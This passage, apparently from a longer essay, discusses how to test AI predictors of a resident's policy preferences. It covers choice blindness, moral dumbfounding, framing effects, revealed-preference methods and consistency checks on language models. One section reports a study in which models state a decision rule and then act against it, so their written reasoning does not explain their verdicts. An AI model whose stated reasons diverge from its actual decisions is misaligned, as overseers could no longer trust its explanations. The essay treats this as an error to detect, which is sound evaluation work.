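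By 2006, Nisbett and Wilson's article was among the most cited in the study of consciousness, but no research programme was continuing its experiments, according to *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006). These researchers' own method let them study individual explanations as well as averages. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

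Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% including those they reported later. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. The team called this *choice blindness*.

It also affects opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% failed to correct at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.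 Holding a strong opinion gave only partial protection, since people missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) describes a political version that Hall and colleagues ran before Sweden's 2010 election. They secretly altered the answers of 113 voters to a 12-question survey so that the totals favoured the rival coalition. The voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of them accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. Afterwards, 48% were open to voting for either side or had switched, including 12% who had been undecided throughout. In a comparison group whose answers were left alone, voting intentions hardly changed. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback also made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

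Recent work suggests that many people in such experiments notice the swap but don't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and were shown the wrong one eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps at once, and 92% including those they identified afterwards. Their pupils also widened more after swaps than after normal trials, even when they didn't mention the swap at the time. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. With black-and-white faces, 23 other participants reported 60% of swaps at once and 72% in total, so choice blindness may still explain some of the original results.

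Social pressure also seems to affect whether people report swaps. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

This criticism suggests that people are more aware of their choices, but it doesn't make their explanations more trustworthy. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. If an organiser misreads Ana's form and asks why she supports the bus, she might give a reason out of politeness. The tester should therefore ask Ana which considerations matter before asking for her verdict, and confirm the verdict with her before asking her to explain it.

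### When people have no reason to give

Ana might also hold a firm view that she can't explain. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave people a story, quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say it was wrong but struggle to explain why.

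*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes how the interviewer rejected each reason based on harm. If someone mentioned deformed children, for example, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. Eventually people ran out of reasons, which Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*. He concluded that reasoning may never have produced the judgement.

In the original, unpublished experiment, students at the University of Virginia also judged a story about cannibalism and one about stealing to save a loved one's life. The experimenter asked them to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Haidt's team expected the students to reason calmly about the theft, but to reject the rest without being able to explain why.

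One objection is that people may not believe the story is harmless. Contraception can fail, and a secret like that can damage a family later. Such risks can still influence the judgement after an interviewer rules them out. Another explanation, from *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, is that people rarely discuss taboos and so have no practice in defending their views on them. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from 2016, when a committee of the Scottish parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and did not address its arguments.

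People often argue about bus fares and clinics, so Ana will usually have something to say about the proposals. The list of reasons should still include "cannot say". If she gives that answer, a predictor that supplies reasons, however eloquent, has got her explanation wrong.

### What a mismatch can show

Suppose a predictor predicts that a shopper will pick the stockings on the far right because of their position. She picks them, but says she did so for their quality. The predictor fails the reasons test, although it was right about both the choice and its cause. A mismatch between the predicted reasons and the ones Ana gives therefore shows that the predictor can't predict what she will say, but doesn't prove that it is wrong about what influences her.

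How serious a mismatch is depends on what the organisers want. If they need only a ranking, a wrong reason is a sign that the predicted ranking may be wrong when circumstances change. If they also plan to read out the predicted reasons to the assembly as Ana's, much as agents on Habermolt write opinions for their users, a mismatch is an error in itself, because the assembly would hear arguments that she doesn't make.

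Two comparisons help interpret the overlap. The tester can ask Ana for her reasons again a few weeks later. If her two explanations overlap by only 0.5, nobody should expect a predictor to do much better. The tester can also calculate how well other residents' reasons match hers, as Pandey and Jajoo did when they shuffled reasons between cases. If a neighbour who shares her verdict matches Ana's reasons as well as the predictor does, the predictor hasn't shown that it knows anything particular about her.

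### Reasons that don't lead to the verdict

Even a reason that matches Ana's may have nothing to do with how the predictor reached its verdict. Wang (2026) studied a similar problem in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, using poker, where a program can check each step. The models had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance at which staying in the game would pay, the rule they were applying and their decision. The rule was to raise the bet if their chance of winning was more than 5 percentage points above the minimum.

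In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%. It restated the rule correctly but didn't raise, saying its hand had only "marginal strength". Among the mistakes for which Wang could read every step, such slips made up a third of Haiku's and 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. All but one of Haiku's 218 slips were too cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the share of decisions with a slip fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

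The models nearly always carried out the decision they had written down, so checking only that step would have revealed almost no errors. Both models are well behind today's best, which may make fewer such errors. But a predictor could similarly write that Ana cares most about cost and that the bus is the cheapest proposal, then rank the bus eighth because late-night services seem risky. The ranking wouldn't follow from what the predictor had written, even if each sentence sounded like her.

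### Changing the reason to see whether the verdict changes

A stronger test is to change the thing the reason refers to. If the predictor claims that Ana opposes the night bus because of its cost, the tester lowers the cost and asks again. Write s(c) for the predicted probability that Ana would support the bus at cost c, with everything else unchanged. If cost counts against the bus, then

s(£500,000) > s(£2 million).

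If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the verdict changes, as the stated reason implies. If it rises only to 0.21, the reason the predictor gave has almost no effect on its answer.

The tester must change only the cost. A bus at a quarter of the price may sound like a bus that runs a quarter as often, so the new version should keep the same timetable and explain that a government grant pays the difference. It also helps to change something the predictor did not mention, such as the colour of the buses, in a separate version, because a predictor that becomes more favourable after any edit would pass the cost test for the wrong reason.

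A verdict can also stay the same after the change even when the reason is real. If Ana would oppose the bus for its cost alone and also for its noise alone, she would still oppose a cheaper bus because of the noise. The tester should then reduce both together. If the predictor still predicts that she would oppose a cheap, quiet bus, its explanation was incomplete or wrong.

Pandey and Jajoo ran a limited version of this test. They switched each of the seven reasons from −1 to +1 in their statistical model, and the predicted chance of a purchase rose each time, as it should. But they changed only the codes for the reasons, not the sunscreens themselves. The full test would cut the price of the Korean brand from 1,299 rupees to 499 and ask the language model for a new prediction.

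This test doesn't depend on whether Ana can explain herself, so it also works for a patient who can no longer speak. But it checks only whether the predictor's reasons agree with its verdicts. A predictor could respond perfectly to every change in cost even if Ana cares only about the noise. Asking her whether a cheaper bus would change her mind is useful but not decisive, because Nisbett and Wilson's students confidently gave wrong answers to a similar question. It is better to show her the cheaper bus on another day, among other proposals, and ask only for her verdict.

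## Should the prediction reproduce the person's own framing effects and cycles?

Ana may be inconsistent herself. Suppose the organisers telephone her and say that the flood barriers would protect exactly 90 homes in 100 and leave exactly 10 to flood. She ranks the barriers second. A month later they call again and mention the 10 flooded homes first. This time she ranks the barriers seventh, although she has said that the order of the two numbers makes no difference. If she spent a week with the engineers' reports, she would rank them fourth, whichever number came first. Two predictors answer for her:

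| | Protected homes first | Flooded homes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's response | 2nd | 7th |
| Ana's considered judgement | 4th | 4th |
| Predictor A | 2nd | 7th |
| Predictor B | 4th | 4th |

Predictor A correctly predicts what Ana says on the telephone but not what she would conclude after a week. Predictor B does the opposite. A's framing effect is therefore accurate if the organisers want to predict her telephone response, but an error if they want her considered judgement.

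If the aim is to predict Ana's response, a framing check is the wrong test, because researchers can ask her the question in both wordings and compare her answers with the predictions. When the aim is to predict her considered judgement, the check assumes that reflection would remove any inconsistency between her answers. That is plausible if she has agreed that the two wordings are equivalent, but people sometimes notice an inconsistency and keep it. If Ana would still keep hers after a week of reflection, a prediction without it would be wrong.

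### How often do people correct themselves?

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, broke one of his own axioms in 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choice problems. In the usual version, the first problem is a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

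The inconsistency is easier to see with 100 numbered lottery tickets. In each problem, 89 of them pay the same whichever option you choose ($1 million in the first problem, nothing in the second). The other 11 offer the same choice both times: either all 11 pay $1 million, or 10 pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, the 89 tickets shouldn't affect your choice, so you should choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Savage thought it over, reversed his choice in the second problem and wrote that he had corrected an error. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) opens by quoting this remark. A good predictor of Savage's considered judgement would have predicted the corrected choices, even though his initial choices violated the principle.

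Allais thought the violation was reasonable, since only the first problem lets you become a millionaire without any risk, and you may value that certainty highly. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people choose, gave each an argument against their choice, and asked them to choose again. The second time, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have expected.

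A new group read and rated both arguments before choosing. They found the argument against Savage's principle more convincing, yet most of them then obeyed the principle in Allais's problem. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) points out that this is puzzling.

These groups were small and the money was imaginary, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a later experiment, with 147 people and real payments, that confirmed the main result. Sixty of them violated the principle before reading any argument, and 61 did afterwards. Many had changed their minds, but about as many had moved away from the principle as towards it. If Ana heard a persuasive speaker for one side during her week, her considered judgement might depend on which side it was.

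Only a handful of experiments have tested whether people see their violations as mistakes, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). Nielsen and Rehbeck described six rules of choice to 110 people, mostly students, and asked, without presenting any arguments, whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C might automatically receive A instead of choosing between A and C. People accepted the rules about 85% of the time. They accepted reversed rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C over A", only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

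The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time. For transitivity, which produced 41 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 66% of cases and dropped it in 5%.

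The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret. Some participants may have been happy with both the rule and their choices, while others may not have understood the conflict or may have been tired. In a version where it cost $1 to reject a rule, people faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last, which suggests fatigue.

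Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people's tendency to correct their choices was less general than it appeared from the totals. They asked whether people revised their choices to fit a sensible rule more often than to fit its reverse. People clearly did so for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that whoever picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule. They found no such evidence for the other four rules, including independence, the rule behind Allais's problem. But some of these comparisons were weak. For example, people corrected 79% of the violations of a rule that they should choose the same way each time, but there were only seven violations of its reverse to compare with.

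A more reflective Ana might not always side with the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online study of the independence axiom with 500 people, who also took a test of whether they stop to check a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those who scored above average changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time.

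Benjamin and colleagues came closer to testing framing effects. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary retirement investments, each presented in several ways. For example, one version showed a gamble followed by a second gamble, while another gave the overall chances. When a student chose differently in two versions, the researchers put both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. The student could then change one choice, both or neither. The researchers also showed students some pairs of choices that already agreed, to find out how often people change an answer just because someone asks about it.

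The 237 students who returned two to four weeks later repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies across presentations fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and their cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. They revised 46.0% of inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of consistent ones. Still, showing people two different answers side by side may suggest that the answers should match, even if the researcher never says so. Some of the inconsistency had also returned by the start of the second session.

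One type of inconsistency did not decline. In these cases, students' choices depended on outcomes that had once been possible but could no longer happen. Under the axiom, such outcomes should be irrelevant, but many students apparently disagreed, even after repeated chances to reconsider.

Asking for reasons can also reduce framing effects. Benjamin and colleagues describe two studies in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between programmes presented in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The framing effect disappeared in one study and shrank in the other. Ana would have to explain herself to other members of the assembly, so her considered judgement should depend less on wording than her telephone answers do.

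Together, these experiments support treating most predicted cycles as errors in predicting considered judgement. The case is weaker for inconsistencies that people can defend, as Allais did. Even when Ana would correct herself, the predictor has to work out which answer she would keep. In the retirement study, students who revised their choices moved on average towards the riskier option, a shift that averaging their original answers would not have predicted.

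### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Economists sometimes try to recover what people "really" prefer by removing the effects of error from their choices. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, correcting the shell's mistakes would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

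Suppose a man takes cake when the cafeteria puts it at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even with perfect attention, information and self-control, he might still feel more like eating whichever food he saw first. He would not be making a mistake about the cake, the fruit or his own feelings. To call one of his choices an error, we would have to assume that he has a preference that doesn't depend on the display, and whether he has one is what we were trying to find out.

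The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists can speak of purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. Benjamin and colleagues report that he sees such preferences as an account of what matters most to a person, which that person can accept or dispute. On this view, Benjamin and colleagues' procedure is one way to learn about purified preferences, because the students themselves decided which choices to revise.

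Infante and colleagues' objection applies to a developer who takes Ana's inconsistent answers, finds the nearest consistent ranking and calls it her considered judgement. It has less force against a predictor that estimates what she would say after a week. The definition of considered judgement doesn't require her to end up consistent. If the man in the cafeteria would still choose by the display after thinking it over, that is his considered judgement, and a faithful predictor would reproduce it.

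### Keeping the choices that no wording contradicts

Welfare economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off, but those people's choices depend on how the options are described. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose relying only on preferences that a person's choices never contradict. Applied to Ana, their method has four steps.

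1. Collect her choices from different sets of proposals, each under every wording.
2. Discard the choices for which there is evidence that she misunderstood the options, for example because she took "10 homes" to mean 10 streets.
3. Put proposal x above proposal y only if she never chooses y when x is available.
4. Leave every other pair unranked.

Write C(X, f) for what she chooses from the set X under wording f. Then x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if

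y ∉ C(X, f) for every wording f and every set X that contains both x and y.

In the example, Ana ranks the barriers second under one wording and seventh under the other. If the other nine proposals stay in the same order and she always chooses the highest-ranked proposal available, her choices under the two wordings differ on only five pairs, which compare the barriers with each of the proposals they drop below. The method keeps the other 40 of her 45 comparisons and leaves open where the barriers belong between second and seventh place.

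It also breaks cycles. Suppose that in pairs she chooses the clinic over the bus, the bus over the barriers, and the barriers over the clinic. If she then picks the clinic from all three, she has chosen both the clinic and the barriers when the other was available, so that pair becomes unranked and the cycle disappears. Whichever of the three she picks, she contradicts one link of the cycle, so P\* can't contain a cycle as long as she also chooses from the full set.

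Bernheim and Rangel's method suits the organisers' problem because it can use one person's choices and doesn't need to assume a consistent inner self. However, it leaves a pair unranked when the person's choice depends on the wording, so adding wordings can increase the number of unranked pairs but never reduce it. A judgement can also be stable across wordings without being considered. Ana might put the clinic first under every wording on the telephone and still drop it to sixth after learning that it is short of staff. The 40 stable comparisons are therefore a reasonable starting point for a predictor, but there may be good reason for its predictions to depart from them.

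### Learning from people who ignore the wording

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck try to fill some of these gaps in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). They study choices between two options under two frames, and infer preferences from the people whose choice would be the same under both. They don't need to observe anyone twice, but they do need four assumptions:

1. Chance, or something equally unrelated to people's preferences, decides who sees which frame.
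2. The frame affects what people choose, but not which option they really prefer.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame pushes people in only one direction. Nobody chooses the barriers only when the wording is less favourable to them.

Suppose the city asks 1,000 residents to choose between the barriers and the clinic. A random half read first about the protected homes, and 60% of them choose the barriers. The other half read first about the flooded homes, and 20% choose the barriers.

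By the fourth assumption, the 20% who choose the barriers under the unfavourable wording would also choose them under the favourable one. The 40% who choose the clinic under the favourable wording would also choose it under the unfavourable one. Since chance divided the residents, both figures should hold for all of them, apart from sampling error. That leaves 40% who follow the wording. If a is the share choosing the barriers under the favourable wording and b the share under the unfavourable one, then the share of consistent residents who prefer the barriers is

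b / (b + 1 − a) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

Averaging the two groups would have given 40%, because it counts the choices of people who follow the wording as if those choices revealed their preferences.

To apply the one-third to everybody, the city must also assume that residents who follow the wording have the same preferences on average as those who don't. This could easily be false. People who live by the river may have thought about flooding for years, and so both favour the barriers and ignore the wording. The city could calculate the share separately for each district and combine the results, but people can also differ in ways nobody has recorded. If three-quarters of those who follow the wording really prefer the barriers, the overall share is 20% plus three-quarters of 40%, or 50%. Without the extra assumption, the city can conclude only that the share lies between 20% and 60%.

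This is indirect evidence about Ana. If she follows the wording, the calculation suggests a one-in-three chance that she really prefers the barriers, provided she resembles the consistent residents. That figure is the same for every resident who follows the wording, so a predictor could start from it and adjust for what it knows about Ana, such as her years as a nurse. The figure also describes what people prefer now, which may change after a week of study.

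### How much inconsistency is there to reproduce?

Framing effects on moral judgement are common but usually modest. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021), Kelsey McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. On average, judgements under positive and negative descriptions differed by 0.50 standard deviations when different people read each description. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when the researchers corrected for this, the difference fell to 0.22. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who read the more favourable wording would give a more favourable judgement than a randomly chosen person who read the other wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

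Joanna Demaree-Cotton, in *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?* (2016), estimated that about 80% of people would make the same moral judgement under either wording. Estimates based on separate groups can miss people whose judgements change in opposite directions, so the real share may be lower. Even so, a predictor of Ana's responses should expect most of her answers to stay the same when the wording changes, and should not add framing effects everywhere just because people are known to have them.

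Language models can exaggerate these effects. Bang and colleagues found that their simulated Americans reacted to news messages several times as strongly as real ones. On classic tests of human judgement, models often understate the effects instead. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used survey data from 2,058 Americans to build digital twins with six models. They told the models to answer only from each person's profile, and compared the twins with the same people on 16 well-known effects. Five of the models reproduced between 5 and 7 of the effects, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

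Some of the twins' answers were more rational than the people's. One task was to guess repeatedly which of two outcomes would occur, when one was more likely. The best strategy is to guess the more likely outcome every time, which all the models did but only 30% of people did. People's estimates of the number of African countries also depended on a number they had just seen. That number had little effect on the twins' estimates, and the twins built with three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. None of the three DeepSeek models reproduced the framing effect.

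The twins also showed much less *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer a greater risk from doing nothing to a smaller risk from acting. In a scenario about a vaccine, around 45% of people typically refuse it, whereas Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for the twins from five of the models.

The twins look more consistent than the people because they hardly model what makes some people refuse the vaccine. Only 2 twins in 1,000 refuse it, compared with about 450 people in 1,000. Zhang and Ma asked for the answers people would actually give, and the twins got those wrong. There is also no evidence that the twins correctly predicted what people would say after thinking it over. Even if half of the people who refused changed their minds on reflection, 225 in 1,000 would still refuse, and the twins would be wrong about nearly all of them.

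A model that reproduced all 16 effects might still predict them for the wrong individuals. For example, a predictor could match the 45% refusal rate by having a random 45% of its twins refuse. Across the tasks, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question was mostly below 0.30.

### Predicting both the response and the revision

The organisers don't have to choose between a predictor that copies Ana's inconsistencies and one that removes them. They can ask for her response under each wording, what she would do on seeing her two answers together, and her considered judgement. For the barriers, a predictor might answer:

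- On the telephone, she will rank them second if the protected homes come first and seventh if the flooded homes come first.
- If someone shows her both answers, there is a 75% chance that she will change at least one of them. If she does, she will most likely rank the barriers fourth both times.
- After a week of study, she would rank them fourth under either wording.

The tester can check the first two parts. Ana answers each wording on a different day. Later she sees some of her inconsistent pairs side by side and may change either answer, both or neither. As in the retirement study, the tester should mix in pairs on which she was consistent, so the exercise doesn't suggest every answer needs correcting. The tester has to record the predictions before she sees the pairs. The tester should also use questions that the organisers don't need answered, because seeing her two answers may change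 her view of the proposal they concern.

Always predicting that people will correct themselves would do badly on this test. In the retirement study, students left their inconsistent choices unchanged more than half the time. A twin that gives the most rational answer under every wording would also miss the difference between Ana's two telephone answers, even if its final ranking looked sensible.

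Her revision is still a response, made in a few minutes without the engineers' reports. A predictor that gets it right has captured something about how she deals with her own inconsistencies, but it could still be wrong about what she would learn in a week. If it predicts that she would keep an inconsistency even after that week, the organisers should record a range for the barriers, such as second to seventh, and decide themselves where to place them in the assembly's ranking.

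## Which failures do consistency checks reliably catch?

Suppose the predictor says that Ana would rank the clinic above the night bus, the bus above the flood barriers, and the barriers above the clinic. If her considered judgement is a ranking, one or two of these answers are wrong, but the cycle doesn't show which. Only the last is wrong if she would rank them clinic, bus, barriers; only the second if she would rank them barriers, clinic, bus; and only the first if she would rank them bus, barriers, clinic. Under the other three possible rankings, two answers are wrong.

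The same reasoning applies to any check that is valid for Ana. Write J(x) for her considered judgement on question x. A check is valid for her if

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(J(x₁), …, J(xₙ)).

If the check is valid for her and the predictor's answers to these questions break S, they can't all match hers, and we can tell this without knowing J(x). A violation doesn't show that the predictor made an error if the check isn't valid for her, for example because she cares about a difference in wording that the tester thought irrelevant.

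Violations also set a minimum number of errors. Suppose a predictor has to choose between two options, and its choice flips between two equivalent wordings of a question. Exactly one of the two answers is wrong, whether the wording or random variation between runs caused the flip. If the choice doesn't flip, the answers are either both right or both wrong. With a flip rate of f, the share of wrong answers therefore lies between f/2 and 1 − f/2. A predictor that flips on 30 of 100 pairs gets between 15% and 85% of its answers wrong, and one that never flips could get anywhere from 0% to 100% wrong.

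### Finding the wrong answer

The tester can look for an answer that appears in many violations. If the predictor's only mistake is to put the last of the ten proposals above the first, that answer appears in all eight resulting cycles, and no other answer appears in more than one. Changing it is the smallest repair. But the same cycles could also arise if that answer were right and at least eight others were wrong.

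When a consistency check fails, the error may be in the answer to either the original question or the reworded one. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the 560,000 tests that Terragni later summarised, using questions with known answers. In roughly half of the tests that broke the expected relation, the original answer was right, so the fault probably lay in the answer to the altered question.

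Identifying the wrong answer still doesn't show what caused it. Terragni notes that in ordinary software, a failed test leads the developer to a particular piece of code. With a language model, the cause may be in the instructions, which the developer can rewrite, or in billions of parameters, which nobody can read line by line.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues first showed that this method works on answers nobody can grade. They began with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning in a position without pawns or castling. Yet across 200,000 such positions, these changes moved Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

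In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The estimates contradict each other, and somebody who studies the board can see that the first was wrong, because the move lets White force checkmate.

They also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. They counted a violation as strong if, for example, the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation check in 10.9% of cases and the paraphrase check in 12.5%. In 16.0%, its forecasts moved the wrong way over time, such as a world record in the 100 metres getting slower. For Bayes' rule, which requires that

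P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A),

the figure was 58.8%. Part of that jump comes from the scoring, since a gap of 0.04 between the two sides was enough to count as strong. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%.

In a test of legal decisions, GPT-3.5 read the records of 1,560 people who had been arrested and decided whether to grant each of them bail. It then decided again after the records were made better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In a separate test, an older model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact to which it gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

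### What newer models still get wrong

Simple rewording now exposes fewer errors, at least in some models. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to paraphrases of a survey question about values roughly 85% of the time, and eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. A paraphrase test can't distinguish between these eight models, although they presumably differ in how well they predict people.

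Consistency checks also catch failures when the rewording is more demanding. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 simple logic questions and four altered versions of each. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of cases. It did well when questions were changed to the passive voice (98.7%), worse with double negatives (84.6%), and worst when statements such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining" (72.4%).

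Reasoning raised the model's score on all five versions to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without reasoning, because reasoning fixed many of its mistakes with negatives but introduced new ones. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times. These models are no longer the newest, but the result shows that which failures a test catches depends on which changes it uses.

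Models can also apply incompatible principles to closely related cases. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OMIT the Action* with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, you are asked whether you will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Someone who answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

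Eight models answered no to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, at 6.3%, but it answered yes to both in 22.7% of pairs, and a double yes is just as inconsistent as a double no. Two other models were more consistent overall, so a tester who counted only the double noes would have been wrong to rank Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

For Ana, the equivalent would be to ask the predictor whether the council should start a night bus, and whether it should cancel one that is due to start next month. If the predictor answers no to both, it may have made an error. But Ana might think that cancelling a promised service is worse than never offering it, and many people see a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. The tester has to ask her before counting such a pair as an error.

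### Caught and missed

The table lists the failures that checks catch well, followed by those they miss.

| Failure | How it arises | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on wording or order | The predictor reacts to a particular word, label or place in the list | Paraphrases and shuffled options |
| The answers are random | The predictor has no stable estimate of what Ana prefers | Repeated questions and a count of cycles |
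| A slanted description changes the answer | The predictor treats emphasis as if it were a fact about the proposal | Complete descriptions with opposite emphasis |
| Quantities have no effect | The predictor recognises "flood barriers" and ignores how many homes they protect | A ladder that includes a change Ana says would alter her ranking |
| Similar cases get incompatible principles | The predictor picks a principle for each case separately, depending on what the description brings to mind | Pairs of cases that differ only in ways Ana considers irrelevant |
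| The reasons have no connection to the verdict | The predictor produces a plausible explanation that plays no part in its choice | Changing whatever the reason refers to |
| One false belief about Ana shapes every answer | The predictor assumes that a former nurse always puts health first | Nothing, because the resulting ranking contains no contradiction |
| One consideration always counts too much | The predictor gives cost twice the weight that Ana would | Nothing, if its rankings still move in the right direction when costs change |
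| A relevant fact is missing | Neither the predictor nor the tester knows that the clinic is short of staff | Nothing, because no test varies the staffing |
| The predictor fails only on untested questions | The tests cover transport and health, and the failures concern housing | Nothing, until someone asks about housing |

The last four are all errors that stay the same under every change the tester tries. The predictor gets the altered question wrong too, so more testing of the same type won't catch them. This was common in Cho and colleagues' tests. In about 27% of all tests, the model passed although its original answer was wrong. In another 10%, its original answer was wrong and it failed. A single test therefore caught only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers.

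Asking the same question repeatedly also fails to reliably catch errors that are the same every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had language models answer science and trivia questions, then drew 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer in larger models, but identical errors did not. Tan and colleagues then tested a method that treats variation between answers as a sign of error, measuring how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the identical ones.

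Comparing predictions with a different model's may catch errors that one model makes consistently. Of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. If two unrelated predictors disagree about Ana, at least one is wrong, even if each is consistent. But their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right than the 9.6% suggests, because both may have learned the same stereotype of retired nurses.

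A badly chosen test can also miss the failures in the upper part of the table. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes their paraphrase and negation checks. A test that only swaps "approve" and "oppose" misses the bias towards affirming answers that Huang found, because both versions contain an affirming answer.

### Proving what a set of tests cannot detect

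In some fields, the rules behind the checks are mathematical theorems, so testers can also prove which errors their checks will miss. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, did this for language models that turn a written planning problem into equations, which a solver then uses to find the best plan. For example, the text might give the price of a van trip and the number of drivers, and ask for the cheapest delivery plan. If the equations are wrong, the solver usually still returns a plan, and there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

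Each number in the text has a role, and the role determines how the result may change. Write v(c) for the highest profit the company can make with capacity c. Then

c′ ≥ c ⇒ v(c′) ≥ v(c),

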